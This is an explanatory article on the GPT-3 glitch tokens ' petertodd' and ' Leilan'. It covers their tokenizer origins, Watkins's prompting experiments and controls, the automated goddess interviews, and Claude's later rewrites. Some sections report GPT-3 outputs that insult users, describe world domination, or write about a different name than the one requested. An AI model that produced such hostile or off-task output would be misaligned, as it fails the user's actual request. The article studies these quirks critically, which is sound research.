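# The " petertodd" and " Leilan" Glitch Tokens in GPT-3

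## What are the " petertodd" and " Leilan" tokens, and where did they come from?

" petertodd" and " Leilan" are two entries in the vocabulary of GPT-3, a large language model that OpenAI released in 2020. The leading space is part of each string. The first is the username of Peter Todd, a Bitcoin developer, and the second is the name of a character in Puzzle & Dragons, a Japanese mobile game. In early 2023, two researchers, Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins, found that GPT-3 often failed to repeat either string when asked. Watkins later collected thousands of outputs in which " petertodd" tended to appear as a villain or trickster and " Leilan" as a goddess. The quotation marks distinguish " petertodd" from Peter Todd himself, because GPT-3's responses to the string are not evidence about him.

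### Tokens, embeddings and temperature

Before a language model processes text, a separate program called the tokenizer splits it into tokens, which are often words or parts of words, and replaces each token with its number in a fixed list. GPT-3's list has 50,257 entries. Many of them include the space before a word, which is why " petertodd" begins with a space. Inside the model, each token has an embedding, a list of numbers that one can picture as a point or direction in space. Training adjusts the embeddings, and tokens with related meanings tend to end up near one another.

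From the embeddings of a prompt the model computes a score z for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities for the next token:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

T is the temperature, which sets how random the choice of token is. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, with scores of 2 and 1. The first has a probability of 73% at T = 1 and 81% at T = 0.7, and its probability approaches 100% as T approaches 0. At T = 0, the software takes the most likely token. After choosing a token, the software adds it to the text and runs the calculation again. The tokens added this way form the completion.

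OpenAI fixed the vocabulary before it trained the model. GPT-3 inherited its list of tokens from GPT-2 (2019), for which OpenAI built the list using byte-pair encoding. This procedure starts from single bytes, finds the two neighbouring units that occur together most often in a body of text, adds the pair to the list as a new unit, and repeats until the list is full. Because frequency is the only criterion, even useless strings get an entry if they recur often enough. Willison (2023), in *Examples of weird GPT-4 behavior for the string " davidjl"*, linked one such entry to a Reddit user, davidjl123, who had made 163,477 posts in a forum whose members count upwards together. Willison suggests that the text used to build the vocabulary presumably included the forum, and that the username got its own token because it appeared so often.

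Glitch tokens, which make a model fail at tasks as simple as repetition, are usually explained as under-trained tokens, meaning that they are in the model's vocabulary but hardly appear in its training text. This can happen when the vocabulary is built from different text than the model is trained on. A token's embedding starts as random numbers and gains meaning only through the passages in which the token occurs, so the embedding of an under-trained token stays close to its starting point. A commenter on *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* explained that the model's output is also affected, because the model learns never to predict a token that never comes next in training, and training never requires it to copy that token from the prompt.

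### How the glitch tokens came to light

Rumbelow and Watkins came across these tokens while working on a method for generating prompts automatically at SERI-MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. They wanted to know whether neighbouring embeddings had related meanings. *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* (Rumbelow and Watkins, 2023) describes how they applied k-means clustering, which sorts points into groups and finds the centre of each, to the embeddings of models such as GPT-J, an open model with GPT-3's vocabulary. The token nearest a group's centre should have been a typical member, but the same few strings kept appearing, among them " SolidGoldMagikarp", " TheNitromeFan" and "cloneembedreportprint". In GPT-J, many of them lay close to the centroid, the average position of all the embeddings.

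Web searches explained little, so Rumbelow and Watkins asked ChatGPT, which treated " SolidGoldMagikarp" as the word "distribute". They then asked a version of GPT-3, at temperature 0, to repeat each of the 50,257 tokens. It failed on a few thousand. They gave these to ChatGPT in lists of fifty, and it reproduced all but 374. They classed about 133 of those as "truly weird" and the other 241 as merely confused. The confused ones were mostly word fragments such as "ignty", which ChatGPT expanded to "sovereignty". Their published list of candidates includes " petertodd" and " Leilan".

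A follow-up test makes it unlikely that models failed to repeat the strings just because they look odd. In *SolidGoldMagikarp II*, Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) gave three open models a few examples of a string and its copy, then a new string to copy. GPT-J copied all 100 ordinary English words and all 100 nonsense strings, but only 17 of 85 glitch tokens. A small version of GPT-2 copied 18 of the 85, and the largest version, GPT-2 XL, copied 43. Nonsense strings are easy to copy because the tokenizer breaks them into familiar pieces, whereas it leaves a glitch token whole.

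A token's position in the embedding space was a less dependable sign. Glitch tokens tended to lie close to the centroid in GPT-J but as far from it as possible in GPT-2 XL. Rumbelow and Watkins suggested that the models' embeddings may have had different starting values. " petertodd" was the 74th closest token to the centroid in GPT-J and unremarkable in the two GPT-2 models. OpenAI had not published GPT-3's embeddings, so nobody outside the company could check the token's position in that model. Under-training in GPT-3 is therefore inferred from the model's behaviour and from related models.

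Watkins discovered by accident that " petertodd" behaved differently from other glitch tokens, according to *The ‘ petertodd’ phenomenon* (2023). Tiny differences between prompts had been producing entirely different completions, so Watkins added "immediately!" to a request to repeat the string. The completion spelled out "Nothing is fair in this world of madness!" in capitals, with hyphens between the letters. The same wording produced nothing noteworthy with any other glitch token, and Watkins began studying this one.

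Most of that work used three versions of GPT-3, which OpenAI offered through a web page called the Playground:

- davinci, the base model, which OpenAI had trained only to continue text;
- davinci-instruct-beta, an early version tuned to follow instructions, and the source of the "madness" completion;
- text-davinci-003, a later version with further training on human preferences, which made it helpful and polite.

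At temperature 0, each model should have given the same completion to the same prompt every time, but with glitch tokens the completions often varied. Rumbelow and Watkins guessed that the top candidates for the next token had such close scores that rounding errors could change which one the model chose. A single completion at temperature 0 is therefore weaker evidence of a model's behavior for these tokens than for ordinary ones.

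### The username

The token " petertodd", number 37444 in the vocabulary, matches the name Todd uses on GitHub, Reddit and his website. Consistent with this, many completions about the token drift towards Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies, and the vocabulary also contains " gmaxwell" (number 31886), the username of Greg Maxwell, another Bitcoin developer and a friend of Todd's. A reader of Watkins's posts found further evidence by automatically searching for prompts that would make " petertodd" GPT-2's most likely continuation. Several of the resulting texts looked like a chat log between Bitcoin developers, with a username, a colon and a remark about "proof of work", and " gmaxwell" appeared in them as well. This suggests that the training data for GPT-2, at least, included the username in similar conversations.

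It is still unclear how two developers' usernames became frequent enough to enter the vocabulary, and then rare enough to glitch. Maxwell joined the discussion and offered what he called a "wild ass guess". Both men had received a lot of abuse on Reddit. Perhaps the text used to build the vocabulary included that abuse, and someone at OpenAI then noticed an early model defaming them and filtered it out of the training text.

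Another commenter replied to Maxwell that this was very unlikely, because OpenAI's descriptions of its early models mention no such filtering and suggest a rather haphazard approach to data, and because ChatGPT could easily summarise both men's careers. Maxwell then proposed a weaker version, in which Reddit's moderators or a general filter against repetitive text removed the comments without singling out the two men, leaving the tokens in the vocabulary without the text they came from. The commenter found that more plausible but questioned the timing. The GPT-2 paper mentions no earlier dataset, so the vocabulary presumably came from the same text that trained the model, and an earlier deletion would have kept the usernames out of both.

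The timing objection is strong for GPT-2 and weaker for GPT-3, which kept the old vocabulary but trained on a new mixture of text. A username could have been common in the old text and rare in the new text without anyone intending it. ChatGPT's knowledge of Peter Todd is also limited evidence, because "Peter Todd" and " petertodd" are different tokens, and a model can learn a lot about him from articles that never use the username. Neither point confirms Maxwell's guess. The two commenters agreed that the two usernames probably share a cause, and that it differs from the one behind the counting forum's names.

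The vocabulary also contains "ertodd", number 36481. Byte-pair encoding made this fragment first and joined it to " pet" some 960 entries later. *A New Class of Glitch Tokens* (Lao Mein, 2024) pointed out that such fragments can become glitch tokens without any filtering. Once the longer token exists, the tokenizer generally uses it instead, and the fragment almost disappears from the training text. The main example was " practition", a leftover from "practitioner", which occurred only 13 times in a public reconstruction of GPT-2's training data. This explains "ertodd" well, but it cannot explain " petertodd", which is the longer token, not a leftover fragment.

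### The game character

The origin of " Leilan" is clearer. Watkins traced it, along with " Skydragon", " Mechdragon", " Dragonbound" and several others, to the game Puzzle & Dragons. A commenter called nostalgebraist then found mangled text dumps connected with the game, apparently log files, in the publicly accessible fifth of the text OpenAI had used to build the vocabulary. " Leilan" is number 50216, within fifty places of the end of the list. Byte-pair encoding adds the most common combinations first, so " Leilan" was barely common enough to be included.

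In the game, Leilan is a fire-element character, a winged woman with flaming swords. Watkins found little prose about her online beyond statistics, strategy advice and two pieces of fan fiction from 2015. The training text probably also included the name in references to Tell Leilan, an archaeological site in Syria that was once a Mesopotamian city.

Watkins states that no Leilan exists in Mesopotamian or any other traditional mythology, and contrasts her with the many Puzzle & Dragons characters named after real deities. A reader familiar with the game qualified this by explaining that Leilan and three of her sisters derive from the four creatures of Chinese astronomy, each of which stands for a quarter of the sky. Haku is the white tiger, Meimei the black tortoise, Karin the blue dragon, and Leilan the red bird, or Vermilion Bird. Early in the game's history, players knew her as Suzaku,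 the bird's Japanese name. The two accounts are compatible if Watkins's statement covers only the name "Leilan", which appears to be the game's own coinage even though the figure behind it is ancient. A model trained on text where the string appeared only in game logs would have had little chance to learn of the connection.

Watkins first attributed " Pyrrha", a token that often came up in completions about " petertodd", to Puzzle & Dragons as well. According to later footnotes, however, the game has no Pyrrha, and the likelier source is Pyrrha Nikos, a warrior in the animated web series RWBY. The evidence for the origin of " Leilan" is stronger because it includes files from the vocabulary's source text, not just a match between a string and a character list.

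### ChatGPT's change of vocabulary and the end of GPT-3

For a few weeks, ChatGPT also behaved oddly with these tokens. It stalled when users asked it to repeat " petertodd", and its poems about the token struck Watkins as almost mystical. This stopped around 14 February 2023. When asked for a poem about " petertodd", ChatGPT now wrote cheerful verse praising Peter Todd, the Bitcoin developer. Rumbelow and Watkins took this to be a patch that OpenAI had made in response to their posts.

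By January 2024 Watkins thought a simpler explanation likelier. OpenAI had probably moved ChatGPT from the old list of 50,257 tokens to a newer one of about 100,000, which has no entry for " petertodd". The difference shows in how each tokenizer handles the same ten characters:

| Vocabulary | Tokens for " petertodd" | Likely exposure in training |
|---|---|---|
| Old, 50,257 entries | " petertodd" | Rare as a unit |
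| Newer, about 100,000 entries | " pet" + "erto" + "dd" | Each piece also occurs in other words |

The newer vocabulary splits " petertodd" into three tokens that appear in many contexts, so the model can connect the sequence with the names Peter and Todd, which occur together most often in writing about cryptocurrency. No deliberate fix was needed. The token " davidjl" supports this explanation, because it remained a single token in the newer vocabulary and Willison reported in June 2023 that GPT-4 still misread it as "jndl", "jspb" or "JDL". A deliberate patch against glitch tokens would probably have covered one of the best-known examples.

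Newer vocabularies also contain under-trained tokens. *What GPT-OSS leaks about OpenAI's training data*, by fi-le, examines gpt-oss, a model whose weights OpenAI published in 2025. It counts about 936 tokens with embeddings unusually close to the origin and concludes that they probably never occurred in training. fi-le proposed that the embeddings were shortened by weight decay, which steadily shrinks a model's weights during training. A commenter objected that developers normally exempt embeddings from weight decay, so the cause is open to question.

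The three GPT-3 versions in the Playground kept the old vocabulary, and " petertodd" and " Leilan" went on producing strange completions there through 2023, though the models' behavior was not entirely stable. Early in the year, davinci-instruct-beta responded with an insult every time it was asked to repeat the glitch token "?????-?????-". When Watkins reran the same prompt late in the year, it repeated the token correctly in about 97% of attempts. Watkins suspected further training, and a reader suggested a change of hardware or software. No one had established the cause when OpenAI withdrew all the GPT-3 models on 4 January 2024.

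## What did GPT-3 write about the two tokens?

In early 2023, davinci-instruct-beta gave two different completions to the same request at temperature 0. About half the time, it produced the "world of madness" sentence that started Watkins's study. Otherwise, it produced a capital N followed by a long string of lowercase ones. In *′ petertodd’’s last stand* (2024), Watkins reported that the sentence had changed by late 2023 to "Nothing is fair enow that is", which the model spelled out over and over. The string of Ns still appeared as before.

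Watkins looked for the original sentence among the five most likely tokens at each step. After the letters of "Nothing is fair", E had 27% of the probability shared among the top five and I had 26%. E led to "enow" and I led to "in this world". Later, the D of "madness" came third with 22%, behind K and N with 25% each. Watkins recovered the whole sentence by taking the most likely token at most steps and the second or third most likely at five of them. Because such small differences decided the wording, the sentence is a poor guide to what the model associated with " petertodd". Repeated sampling is a better guide, and most of Watkins's other results come from runs at temperature 0.7, typically with 250 completions per prompt.

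### Villains in davinci-instruct-beta

When Watkins asked davinci-instruct-beta what it could say about the string " petertodd", many completions responded as if the question were about another word, such as "nanometre", "neutrino" or "nationalism". Most of these words began with N but otherwise had little in common. A more casual prompt, "So what's the deal with" followed by the token, produced words with a clearer theme. The most common were "tyrant", "antagonist", "entitlement" and "neoliberalism", and "nihilist" was also frequent. However, the list included harmless words with similar spellings, such as "antidote" and "enthusiast", so spelling may have mattered as well as meaning. Watkins had the same impression from prompts that asked the model to spell the token, where both sound and meaning seemed to affect the result.

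The model's poems about " petertodd" were mostly bleak. Watkins archived 400 of them unedited, 200 from each of two prompts. Their subjects include tyranny, decay and the end of the world. One reads, "I don't know what / this is, / but I'm sure / it's bad." Far fewer were kindly, including one thanking someone for throwing the speaker a life raft. Others rambled without any particular mood or turned to cryptocurrency. Watkins did not publish a count of each kind.

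The character-matching test did produce counts. Each prompt began with OpenAI's standard introduction to a helpful and friendly AI assistant, then asked which character from a given setting was most closely related to " petertodd". It ended partway through the assistant's answer, so that a name had to come next. *The ‘ petertodd’ phenomenon* gives these results for runs of 250:

| Setting | Most common answer | Next most common |
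|---|---|---|
| The Bible | Satan, 75 | Judas Iscariot, 22 |
| The Lord of the Rings | Sauron, 78 | Gollum, 71 |
| Harry Potter | Voldemort, 89 | Albus Dumbledore, 25 |
| Doctor Who | The Master, 151 | The Doctor, 55 |
| Star Trek | Q, 131 | The Borg, 11 |
| Star Wars | Darth Sidious, 93 | Jar Jar Binks, 40 |
| Shakespeare | Iago, 78 | Macbeth, 20 |
| The Simpsons | Mr Burns, 47 | Ned Flanders and Nelson Muntz, 28 each |
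| Comic books | Ultron, 53 | Galactus, 18 |
| Greek mythology | Prometheus, 60 | Hades, 13 |
| Hindu deities | Shiva, 58 | Vishnu, 48 |
| Tarot cards | The Tower, 142 | The Devil, 35 |

The full comic-book tally adds up to 273, so at least one of its figures is wrong. In the Bible run, another 26 answers were "The Devil" or "Lucifer", bringing the total for Satan under any name to 101, or 40%. The Tower card traditionally stands for sudden and violent change.

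The answers are less villainous where the setting has no obvious chief villain. Prometheus stole fire for humanity's benefit, and the Hindu answers divided fairly evenly among the three principal gods, with Brahma third at 41. Watkins suggested that The Master's count may be high because Doctor Who so clearly sets a single villain against a single hero. The post gives no equivalent counts for other strings, so readers cannot tell how often the model would have answered "Satan" or "Voldemort" for any unfamiliar name.

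Watkins got similar themes from storytelling prompts without asking for a character. The prompt was "This is the tale of", followed by the token and the word "and". Almost 20% of 250 completions involved a quest to rule, conquer or destroy the world or the universe.

### The base model, davinci

The base model often wrote similar stories from the same opening, but at temperature 0 it wrote that " petertodd" was saving the world. Its animal fables were often cruel. In one, a wolf celebrated having crushed a sheep psychologically, and in another, a dead swan turned the water black. Watkins chose these examples from many, but the uncurated completions for the goat, peacock and amoeba versions are also public.

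Some of the most extreme davinci outputs came from prompts that already contained earlier output. Watkins asked what kind of astronomical object " petertodd" would be, expecting a black hole. The completion described it as a planet and then as "a self-modifying loop". Watkins added these lines to the prompt, and the longer prompt reliably produced malevolent and grandiose text. Several of the memorable lines that Watkins collected from various prompts adapt well-known material. One passage repeats the speech about the killer robot in the film *The Terminator*, and the line that " petertodd" "doesn't sleep, it waits" is a Chuck Norris joke with the name changed.

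Similar caution applies to the simulated interviews with " petertodd", because their opening lines introduced it as a "deity" or an "entity". One prompt described an arrogant "linguistic entity" that had surfaced in an advanced language model. Watkins acknowledged that the resulting talk of world domination was "not that surprising".

### Heroes and hermits in text-davinci-003

text-davinci-003 gave much less sinister answers to the character-matching prompts. Its leading biblical match was Melchizedek, a priest and king who blesses Abraham. For Star Trek it was Data, the android officer, and for the Tarot it was the Hermit. The others that Watkins listed were Severus Snape, Comic Book Guy, C-3PO and Shakespeare's Prospero. Most of these characters are learned, solitary or both, though Watkins noted that in some other settings the two models' answers overlapped.

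The contrast was sharpest when Watkins asked each model to complete a sentence that called " petertodd" "the archetype of" something. An archetype is a character type that recurs in the stories of many cultures. At temperature 0, davinci and davinci-instruct-beta both answered with the anti-hero, and text-davinci-003 answered with the hero. Watkins attributed the reversal to the training that made text-davinci-003 helpful and polite. This explanation is plausible and fits the milder character matches, but three completions are weak evidence about the effects of training.

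text-davinci-003 also had another way of avoiding an unpleasant portrait of " petertodd", which was to write about something else.

### How one name replaced another

Watkins uses "transposition" or "deflection" to describe cases where the model accepts a request about one name and then writes about a different one. For example, Watkins asked for a poem about " petertodd" and began the assistant's reply with "Sure, here is a poem about". The base model usually continued with an evasive phrase such as "him", "you" or "that word". The text-davinci-003 model usually named another glitch token and then wrote a competent, rather bland poem about courage, wisdom or beauty.

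Watkins ran this prompt 2,000 times in text-davinci-003 at temperature 0.7 and counted the names that appeared:

| Name | Poems mentioning it | Share of 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| " Leilan" | 1,042 | 52% |
| " Pyrrha" | 488 | 24% |
| " Skydragon" | 485 | 24% |
| " Tsukuyomi" | 168 | 8% |
| " petertodd" | 12 | 0.6% |
| "Ultron" | 7 | 0.4% |

The categories overlap because a poem could mention several names. In some poems, GPT-3 announced Skydragon as the subject and then praised Leilan. It mentioned " petertodd", the requested subject, in only about one poem in 170, or 0.6%. Watkins's post gives this share as 6%, which is an arithmetic slip.

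When Watkins casually tried made-up names, text-davinci-003 wrote verse about the name in the request, so an unfamiliar name alone was not enough to cause a substitution. Other glitch tokens did cause substitutions, but " petertodd" led to a wider range of replacements than any other token Watkins had tried. For months, no prompt about another token produced " petertodd". The first example came in late July 2023, when a prompt about "reportprint" and " gmaxwell" produced a story in which " petertodd" helped to develop Bitcoin.

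A single poem request might have favoured some names over others, so Watkins ran a broader test shortly before OpenAI withdrew the models. He combined 96 ways of making a request with 48 types of text to produce 4,608 prompts. The requests ranged from polite to threatening, and one asked for help with "evil plans for world domination". The types of text included psalms, obituaries, dad jokes and YouTube comments. Every prompt ended just before the model would name its subject, and Watkins recorded the scores of the five most likely next tokens. One token was enough to identify names such as " Leilan", which are single tokens.

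Watkins then applied the softmax function to those five scores alone, so the resulting percentages add up to 100% regardless of how likely other tokens were. The percentages are useful for ranking the names, but they overstate the actual probabilities, which were generally about half as large when Watkins ran 1,000 completions of the same prompt at temperature 1.

On this measure, " Skydragon" and " Leilan" both averaged 0.22 across all the prompts, and " Pyrrha" averaged 0.11. " Tsukuyomi", " petertodd" itself, " sqor" and " Ultron" came next. " Leilan" no longer had a clear lead, but it had the highest individual scores. Its top hundred ranged from 0.69 to 0.90, compared with 0.50 to 0.62 for " Skydragon". The two tests are not directly comparable, because the first counted mentions anywhere in a poem and the second counted only the subject announced at the start.

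The wording of the request affected which name appeared. *′ petertodd’’s last stand* gives three typical cases. A request for a beautiful psalm led to Leilan, one for a futuristic blurb led to Skydragon, and a warning to assist with world domination led to Ultron. Some of the character of these outputs therefore came from the request, so comparisons with other strings in the same prompt are especially valuable.

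### Artificial intelligence and the control prompts

Watkins made such comparisons when text-davinci-003 began to describe " petertodd" as an AI system. A control prompt is the same prompt with a different string in it, and Watkins used two strings. " petertogg" is a made-up name that looks almost the same, and " gmaxwell" is the other Bitcoin developer's username, which is also a glitch token. The table shows the share of completions that mentioned AI at temperature 0.7:

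| Prompt | " petertodd" | " petertogg" | " gmaxwell" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Tell me something reassuring about" it | About 15% | 0% | 0% |
| "What do you get when you cross" it "with language?" | About 35% | About 4% | 6% |
| What if you allowed it "to steer human civilisation?" | Almost 60% | About 4% | About 4% |

The 15% for the first prompt covers descriptions of " petertodd" as a powerful AI system, most of which used the name Proteus, a shape-shifting Greek god. The " petertodd" figure for the third prompt includes mentions of computer algorithms. Almost 25% of those completions named Ultron, a villainous AI from Marvel Comics, and neither control produced Ultron.

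These are the strongest results in the post. If each figure comes from 250 completions, as most in the post do, sampling error could move the 35% by about six percentage points either way, far less than the gap between it and the controls. The " petertogg" results show that the prompt's wording and an odd-looking name are not enough to explain the association. The " gmaxwell" results show the same for a Bitcoin connection and for being a glitch token, although this is only one other glitch token. The controls do not explain why " petertodd" had this association, and they apply only to text-davinci-003.

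That model did not always portray the AI as a villain. Its haiku about " petertodd" included cheerful verses on robots working for Ultron. Another prompt was about " petertodd" and "Negatron", a name that Watkins had seen in earlier output and traced to a Power Rangers character. About 10% of completions described " petertodd" as a powerful or renegade AI, or the creator of one. This is weaker evidence, because "Negatron" sounds like a robot's name and Watkins reported no control for it.

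### A goddess called Leilan

The substitutions led Watkins to test " Leilan" directly. The main prompt was the name followed by "is the archetype of", which Watkins ran 500 times in each model at temperature 0.7. The table gives the share of completions that mentioned each theme:

| Theme | text-davinci-003 | davinci-instruct-beta | davinci |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goddess | 93% | 67% | 43% |
| Mesopotamia | 87% | 1% | 6% |
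| Fertility | 87% | 16% | 8% |
| Motherhood | 66% | 58% | 32% |
| War | 26% | 6% | 15% |
| Love | 15% | 6% | 5% |
| Moon | 8% | 10% | 3% |

All three models often described a goddess, and motherhood was a common theme in each. References to Mesopotamia were common only in text-davinci-003's answers, so the detailed picture of an ancient Near Eastern fertility goddess comes mainly from that model. davinci gave the most varied answers, and more than half of them did not mention a goddess.

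The moon was rare in all three, even though Watkins often describes Leilan as a moon goddess. That description came mainly from poems. Watkins generated 250 poems about " Leilan" with each of the two later models, and the poems portrayed her as a goddess of the moon, beauty and love. The moon may have appeared partly because it is a common subject of poetry. The game's Leilan is a fire character with no connection to the moon.

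The historical details in the completions were often wrong. text-davinci-003 called Leilan the patron goddess of Uruk, but that was Inanna, also known as Ishtar. Other completions made her the patron of Tyre, whose patron was the god Melqart. These errors suggest that the models attached the name to a familiar type of goddess and added details from real ones.

In stories, " Leilan" tended to have the opposite effect to " petertodd". A davinci story about " petertodd" and a duck was likely to include the Devil, torture or a fight. When " Leilan" replaced " petertodd" in the prompt, the story was more likely to be about a little girl who finds a wounded duck and nurses it back to health. When Watkins asked text-davinci-003 what would happen if " Leilan" steered human civilisation, many of its answers were utopian.

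text-davinci-003 also connected " Leilan" with AI. Watkins asked what kind of technology it would associate with her, and 62% of 250 completions mentioned AI, while 28% mentioned robotics. In davinci-instruct-beta, only 3.2% mentioned either. The 62% is harder to interpret than the results for " petertodd", because a question about technology invites such answers and Watkins reported no control with another name.

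### Stories about both tokens

Watkins also put both names in one prompt, which began "This is the tale of Leilan and petertodd". davinci-instruct-beta repeatedly made them twin deities of light and dark, or of fire and ice. In many versions they had once lived in harmony but became estranged. The base model, davinci, also set them against each other. In one completion, a simulated Leilan complained that " petertodd" represented death, destruction and entropy, and added, "He makes my vines wilt."

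In text-davinci-003 the two characters were often allies, and in the other models they were not always opposed. Watkins collected many of these stories and had GPT-4 summarise them. In the summary, Leilan was consistently nurturing and protective, but " petertodd" varied from a demon or lord of the underworld to Leilan's brother or lover. Watkins gave no counts for these themes and no results for a different pair of names, so it is unclear how much of the stories' content came from the request for a tale about two characters.

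GPT-3 sometimes replaced " petertodd" with "Leilan" even when asked to compare the two. In a simulated interview with Leilan's creator, Watkins asked text-davinci-003 whether Leilan and " petertodd" were the same character. Some completions answered that Leilan and Leilan were two different characters, and others that Leilan and Leilan were the same.

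## How did Leilan become a character with followers?

The glitch tokens were briefly famous in early 2023. " SolidGoldMagikarp" became a minor meme. In *Meet The AI Hackers Wielding Glitch Tokens*, ejfox (2024) recalled jokes about shouting it at an AI police officer to escape arrest. Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, showed on YouTube how davinci-instruct-beta responded to "?????-?????-" with an insult. Watkins published the goddess outputs that April in the long post about " petertodd".

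At least one person online suggested that Rumbelow and Watkins had made up their findings. According to *′ petertodd’’s last stand*, this did not worry Watkins at first, because anyone could run the prompts in the Playground. They would not be able to once GPT-3 was gone, so in late 2023 he set out to screen-record the most striking outputs, and found that some had changed. Miles's video was then useful as an independent record of the earlier insult.

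Watkins opened the April post by saying it was not meant to defame anyone called Peter Todd. He later told ejfox that he felt for the Bitcoin developer of that name, but that "fortunately, he finds this hilarious". This account of Todd's reaction is second-hand, as ejfox did not quote Todd.

Commenters mentioned other Peter Todds. Hamish Peter Todd wondered whether his own posts about video games, or his documentary about viruses, had influenced the model. Watkins found that the tokenizer split Hamish's username into "ham", "ish", "pet" and "ertodd", so the username probably had not contributed to " petertodd". Another commenter's best friend was a Peter Todd who taught cognitive science in Indiana.

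Watkins had hoped the darker outputs would alarm people enough to help slow AI development. By his own account, they didn't, though a few commenters called them terrifying. Some readers were more taken with the characters. One cast the pair as an evil god of entropy and a goddess of life, and asked which would win. Another wrote "LEILAN 2024!" and suggested that an AI system struggling with safety tests might do better if it asked what Leilan would do.

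### The interviews

In GPT-3's last weeks, Watkins turned from " petertodd" to " Leilan". Later models would not have the token, and he thought that a large collection of text might help researchers look for the same character in them. He automated the work by having two models talk to each other:

1. Watkins's program began a transcript with a fixed introduction to an interview with " Leilan".
2. GPT-4 read the transcript and wrote the next question. Its instructions told it to play a quick-thinking, open-minded and sympathetic podcast host.
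3. The program added the question to the transcript, followed by " Leilan" and a colon, and sent the text to GPT-3.
4. GPT-3 continued the transcript with her reply. If it also invented the next question or added a commentary, the program deleted the extra text.
5. The transcript went back to GPT-4, and the exchange continued until GPT-4 wrote "BAIL".

When an interview grew too long for the models to read at once, the program replaced part of the middle with "[corrupted text]" and kept the introduction, the first few exchanges and the most recent ones. It reserved at least 750 tokens for each answer. If GPT-3 used all of them and stopped mid-sentence, the program added "[inaudible]", which gave GPT-4 a plausible reason for the break.

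Watkins ran the interviews with davinci, davinci-instruct-beta and text-davinci-003. In later sessions, GPT-4 played the interviewer, as either an art therapist or a "utopiographer" who asked about ideal societies. The interviews produced more than 6,000 pages, far more than Watkins expected ever to read. He later organised them into 600 transcripts.

### What the introduction supplied

In the podcast version of the fictional introduction, the host welcomes Leilan and reads a poem that GPT-3 had written about her in early 2023. The host says the poem now seems to have heralded her emergence into our world. Watkins described the set-up as GPT-3 playing a future language model, which was playing a goddess who had emerged from its internal structure.

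The prompt for GPT-3's first answer already contained a goddess and the idea that she had appeared inside an AI, and the program kept both in the prompt for every later answer. GPT-3 therefore did not have to invent either. Watkins had chosen the poem fairly arbitrarily from hundreds, to "amplify the signal" he saw in the token's outputs. When a davinci completion had Leilan ask why she, "and not some other archetype", had appeared in this model, it was elaborating on the prompt's premise.

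Some of the material also came from the questions. Watkins used GPT-4 as the interviewer partly to avoid accusations that a human had asked leading questions, but GPT-4 asked them too. In one session it asked whether mindfulness, yoga and meditation could become part of daily life and foster "stress management, emotional health, curiosity, creativity, empathy" and a sense of unity. In reply, text-davinci-003 said it could certainly envision this and repeated the list of benefits almost word for word.

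The three models still produced different Leilans. davinci wrote wild, poetic proclamations and sometimes switched into Tibetan, Arabic, Japanese or Tamil script. Its Leilan once called herself a shapeshifter and a trickster, although Watkins usually associated the trickster with " petertodd". text-davinci-003 gave calm spiritual advice and continued the conversation indefinitely, whereas davinci-instruct-beta tended to end the session. In the final hours Watkins took over as interviewer and asked Leilan who she really was. One answer was "a fragment of your culture that has emerged into physical existence", and more than once the whole reply was an emoticon of a disapproving stare.

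Watkins thought the passages he had read were coherent enough to suggest a single underlying character, but he had read only part of the collection and offered no measure of coherence. He also acknowledged that the set-up would have produced interesting text even without an unusual token.

Shortly after OpenAI withdrew GPT-3, Watkins ran the same program with GPT-3.5 models, which had a different vocabulary, and reported that "the character noticeably disintegrated". This is the nearest thing to a control, and it suggests that the introduction and questions alone were not enough to produce the character. But GPT-3.5 also differed from GPT-3 in its training, and Watkins gave no examples or figures. A better test would have been to keep GPT-3 and change only the name in the introduction, but he reported no such test.

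GPT-4 also contributed to the mythology through letters about the tokens, which Watkins asked it to write in an uncanny tone and in the voice of Carl Jung, the psychiatrist who made the idea of archetypes famous. One letter raised the possibility that the tokens were forming "a pantheon of machine 'gods'". Watkins found the letters close to his own interpretation and believed that GPT-4 had reached it almost independently, although it wrote them after a long conversation in which it had been analysing outputs about " petertodd", " Leilan" and " Skydragon".

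### The texts written by Claude

With GPT-3 gone, the project continued Leilan's story with Claude, Anthropic's family of language models. According to a note from the project, *The “de-Opus3-ification” agenda*, the project prompted Claude 3 Opus with the GPT-3 texts, and the model continued writing in Leilan's voice. The project calls these new texts "transmissions". They appear to be the "OVS transmissions" that one reader mentioned when describing a collection of Leilan material.

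Claude has its own embeddings, so it could not directly inherit any peculiarities of GPT-3's " Leilan" token. It could learn about the character only from text in the prompt or its training data. Claude 3 models also produced spiritual themes with little prompting, so Claude 3 Opus's fluent portrayal of Leilan as a goddess is weak evidence about GPT-3.

The project concluded that Claude 3 Opus had imposed its own style on the transmissions. The note lists heavy use of capitals, alliteration, rhythmic repetition, stacked exclamation marks and "manic, almost breathless enthusiasm". It also attributes to Opus the idea that the merging of organic and synthetic life should be welcomed. To correct this, the project had a later model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, rewrite the transmissions and keep only what was "genuinely Leilan". The note compares the rewriting to archaeological restoration and says that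 both versions have value.

Sonnet 4.5 probably could not have made that distinction reliably. The note describes the original Leilan as grounded and direct, but the GPT-3 samples that Watkins published include long proclamations entirely in capitals. In another sample, more than a dozen consecutive lines begin with "I am the". So at least two of the supposed marks of Claude 3 Opus were already in GPT-3's text. The note also calls the GPT-3 material "spontaneous", which does not fit the interviews. The rewriting makes the character more consistent by bringing her closer to the project's idea of her, so the revised texts are not evidence that she was consistent to begin with.

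### Devotees, a crypto token and HBO

The claim that Leilan had a religious following comes from *Glitchcraft*, an article by the journalist Prideaux (2025) in the newsletter *Ecstatic Integration*. *Glitchcraft* describes a "self-generated religion" with devotees, a possible HBO documentary and a traded crypto token, which is a digital asset unrelated to the tokens in a model's vocabulary.

Three weeks later, *Self-generated spirituality by AI?* (2025), in Religion Watch, which Baylor University hosts, repeated the claims about devotees and the crypto token. It was summarising Prideaux's article, so it does not independently confirm them. It adds that the token appeared by late 2024, after stories about Leilan had attracted cryptocurrency speculators.

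| Claim | Support | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Leilan had devotees | Prideaux, repeated by Religion Watch | How many there were and what they did |
| People traded a Leilan crypto token | Prideaux, repeated by Religion Watch | Who created it, its price and the number of buyers |
| HBO might make a documentary | Prideaux, who called it only a possibility | Whether HBO ever commissioned one |

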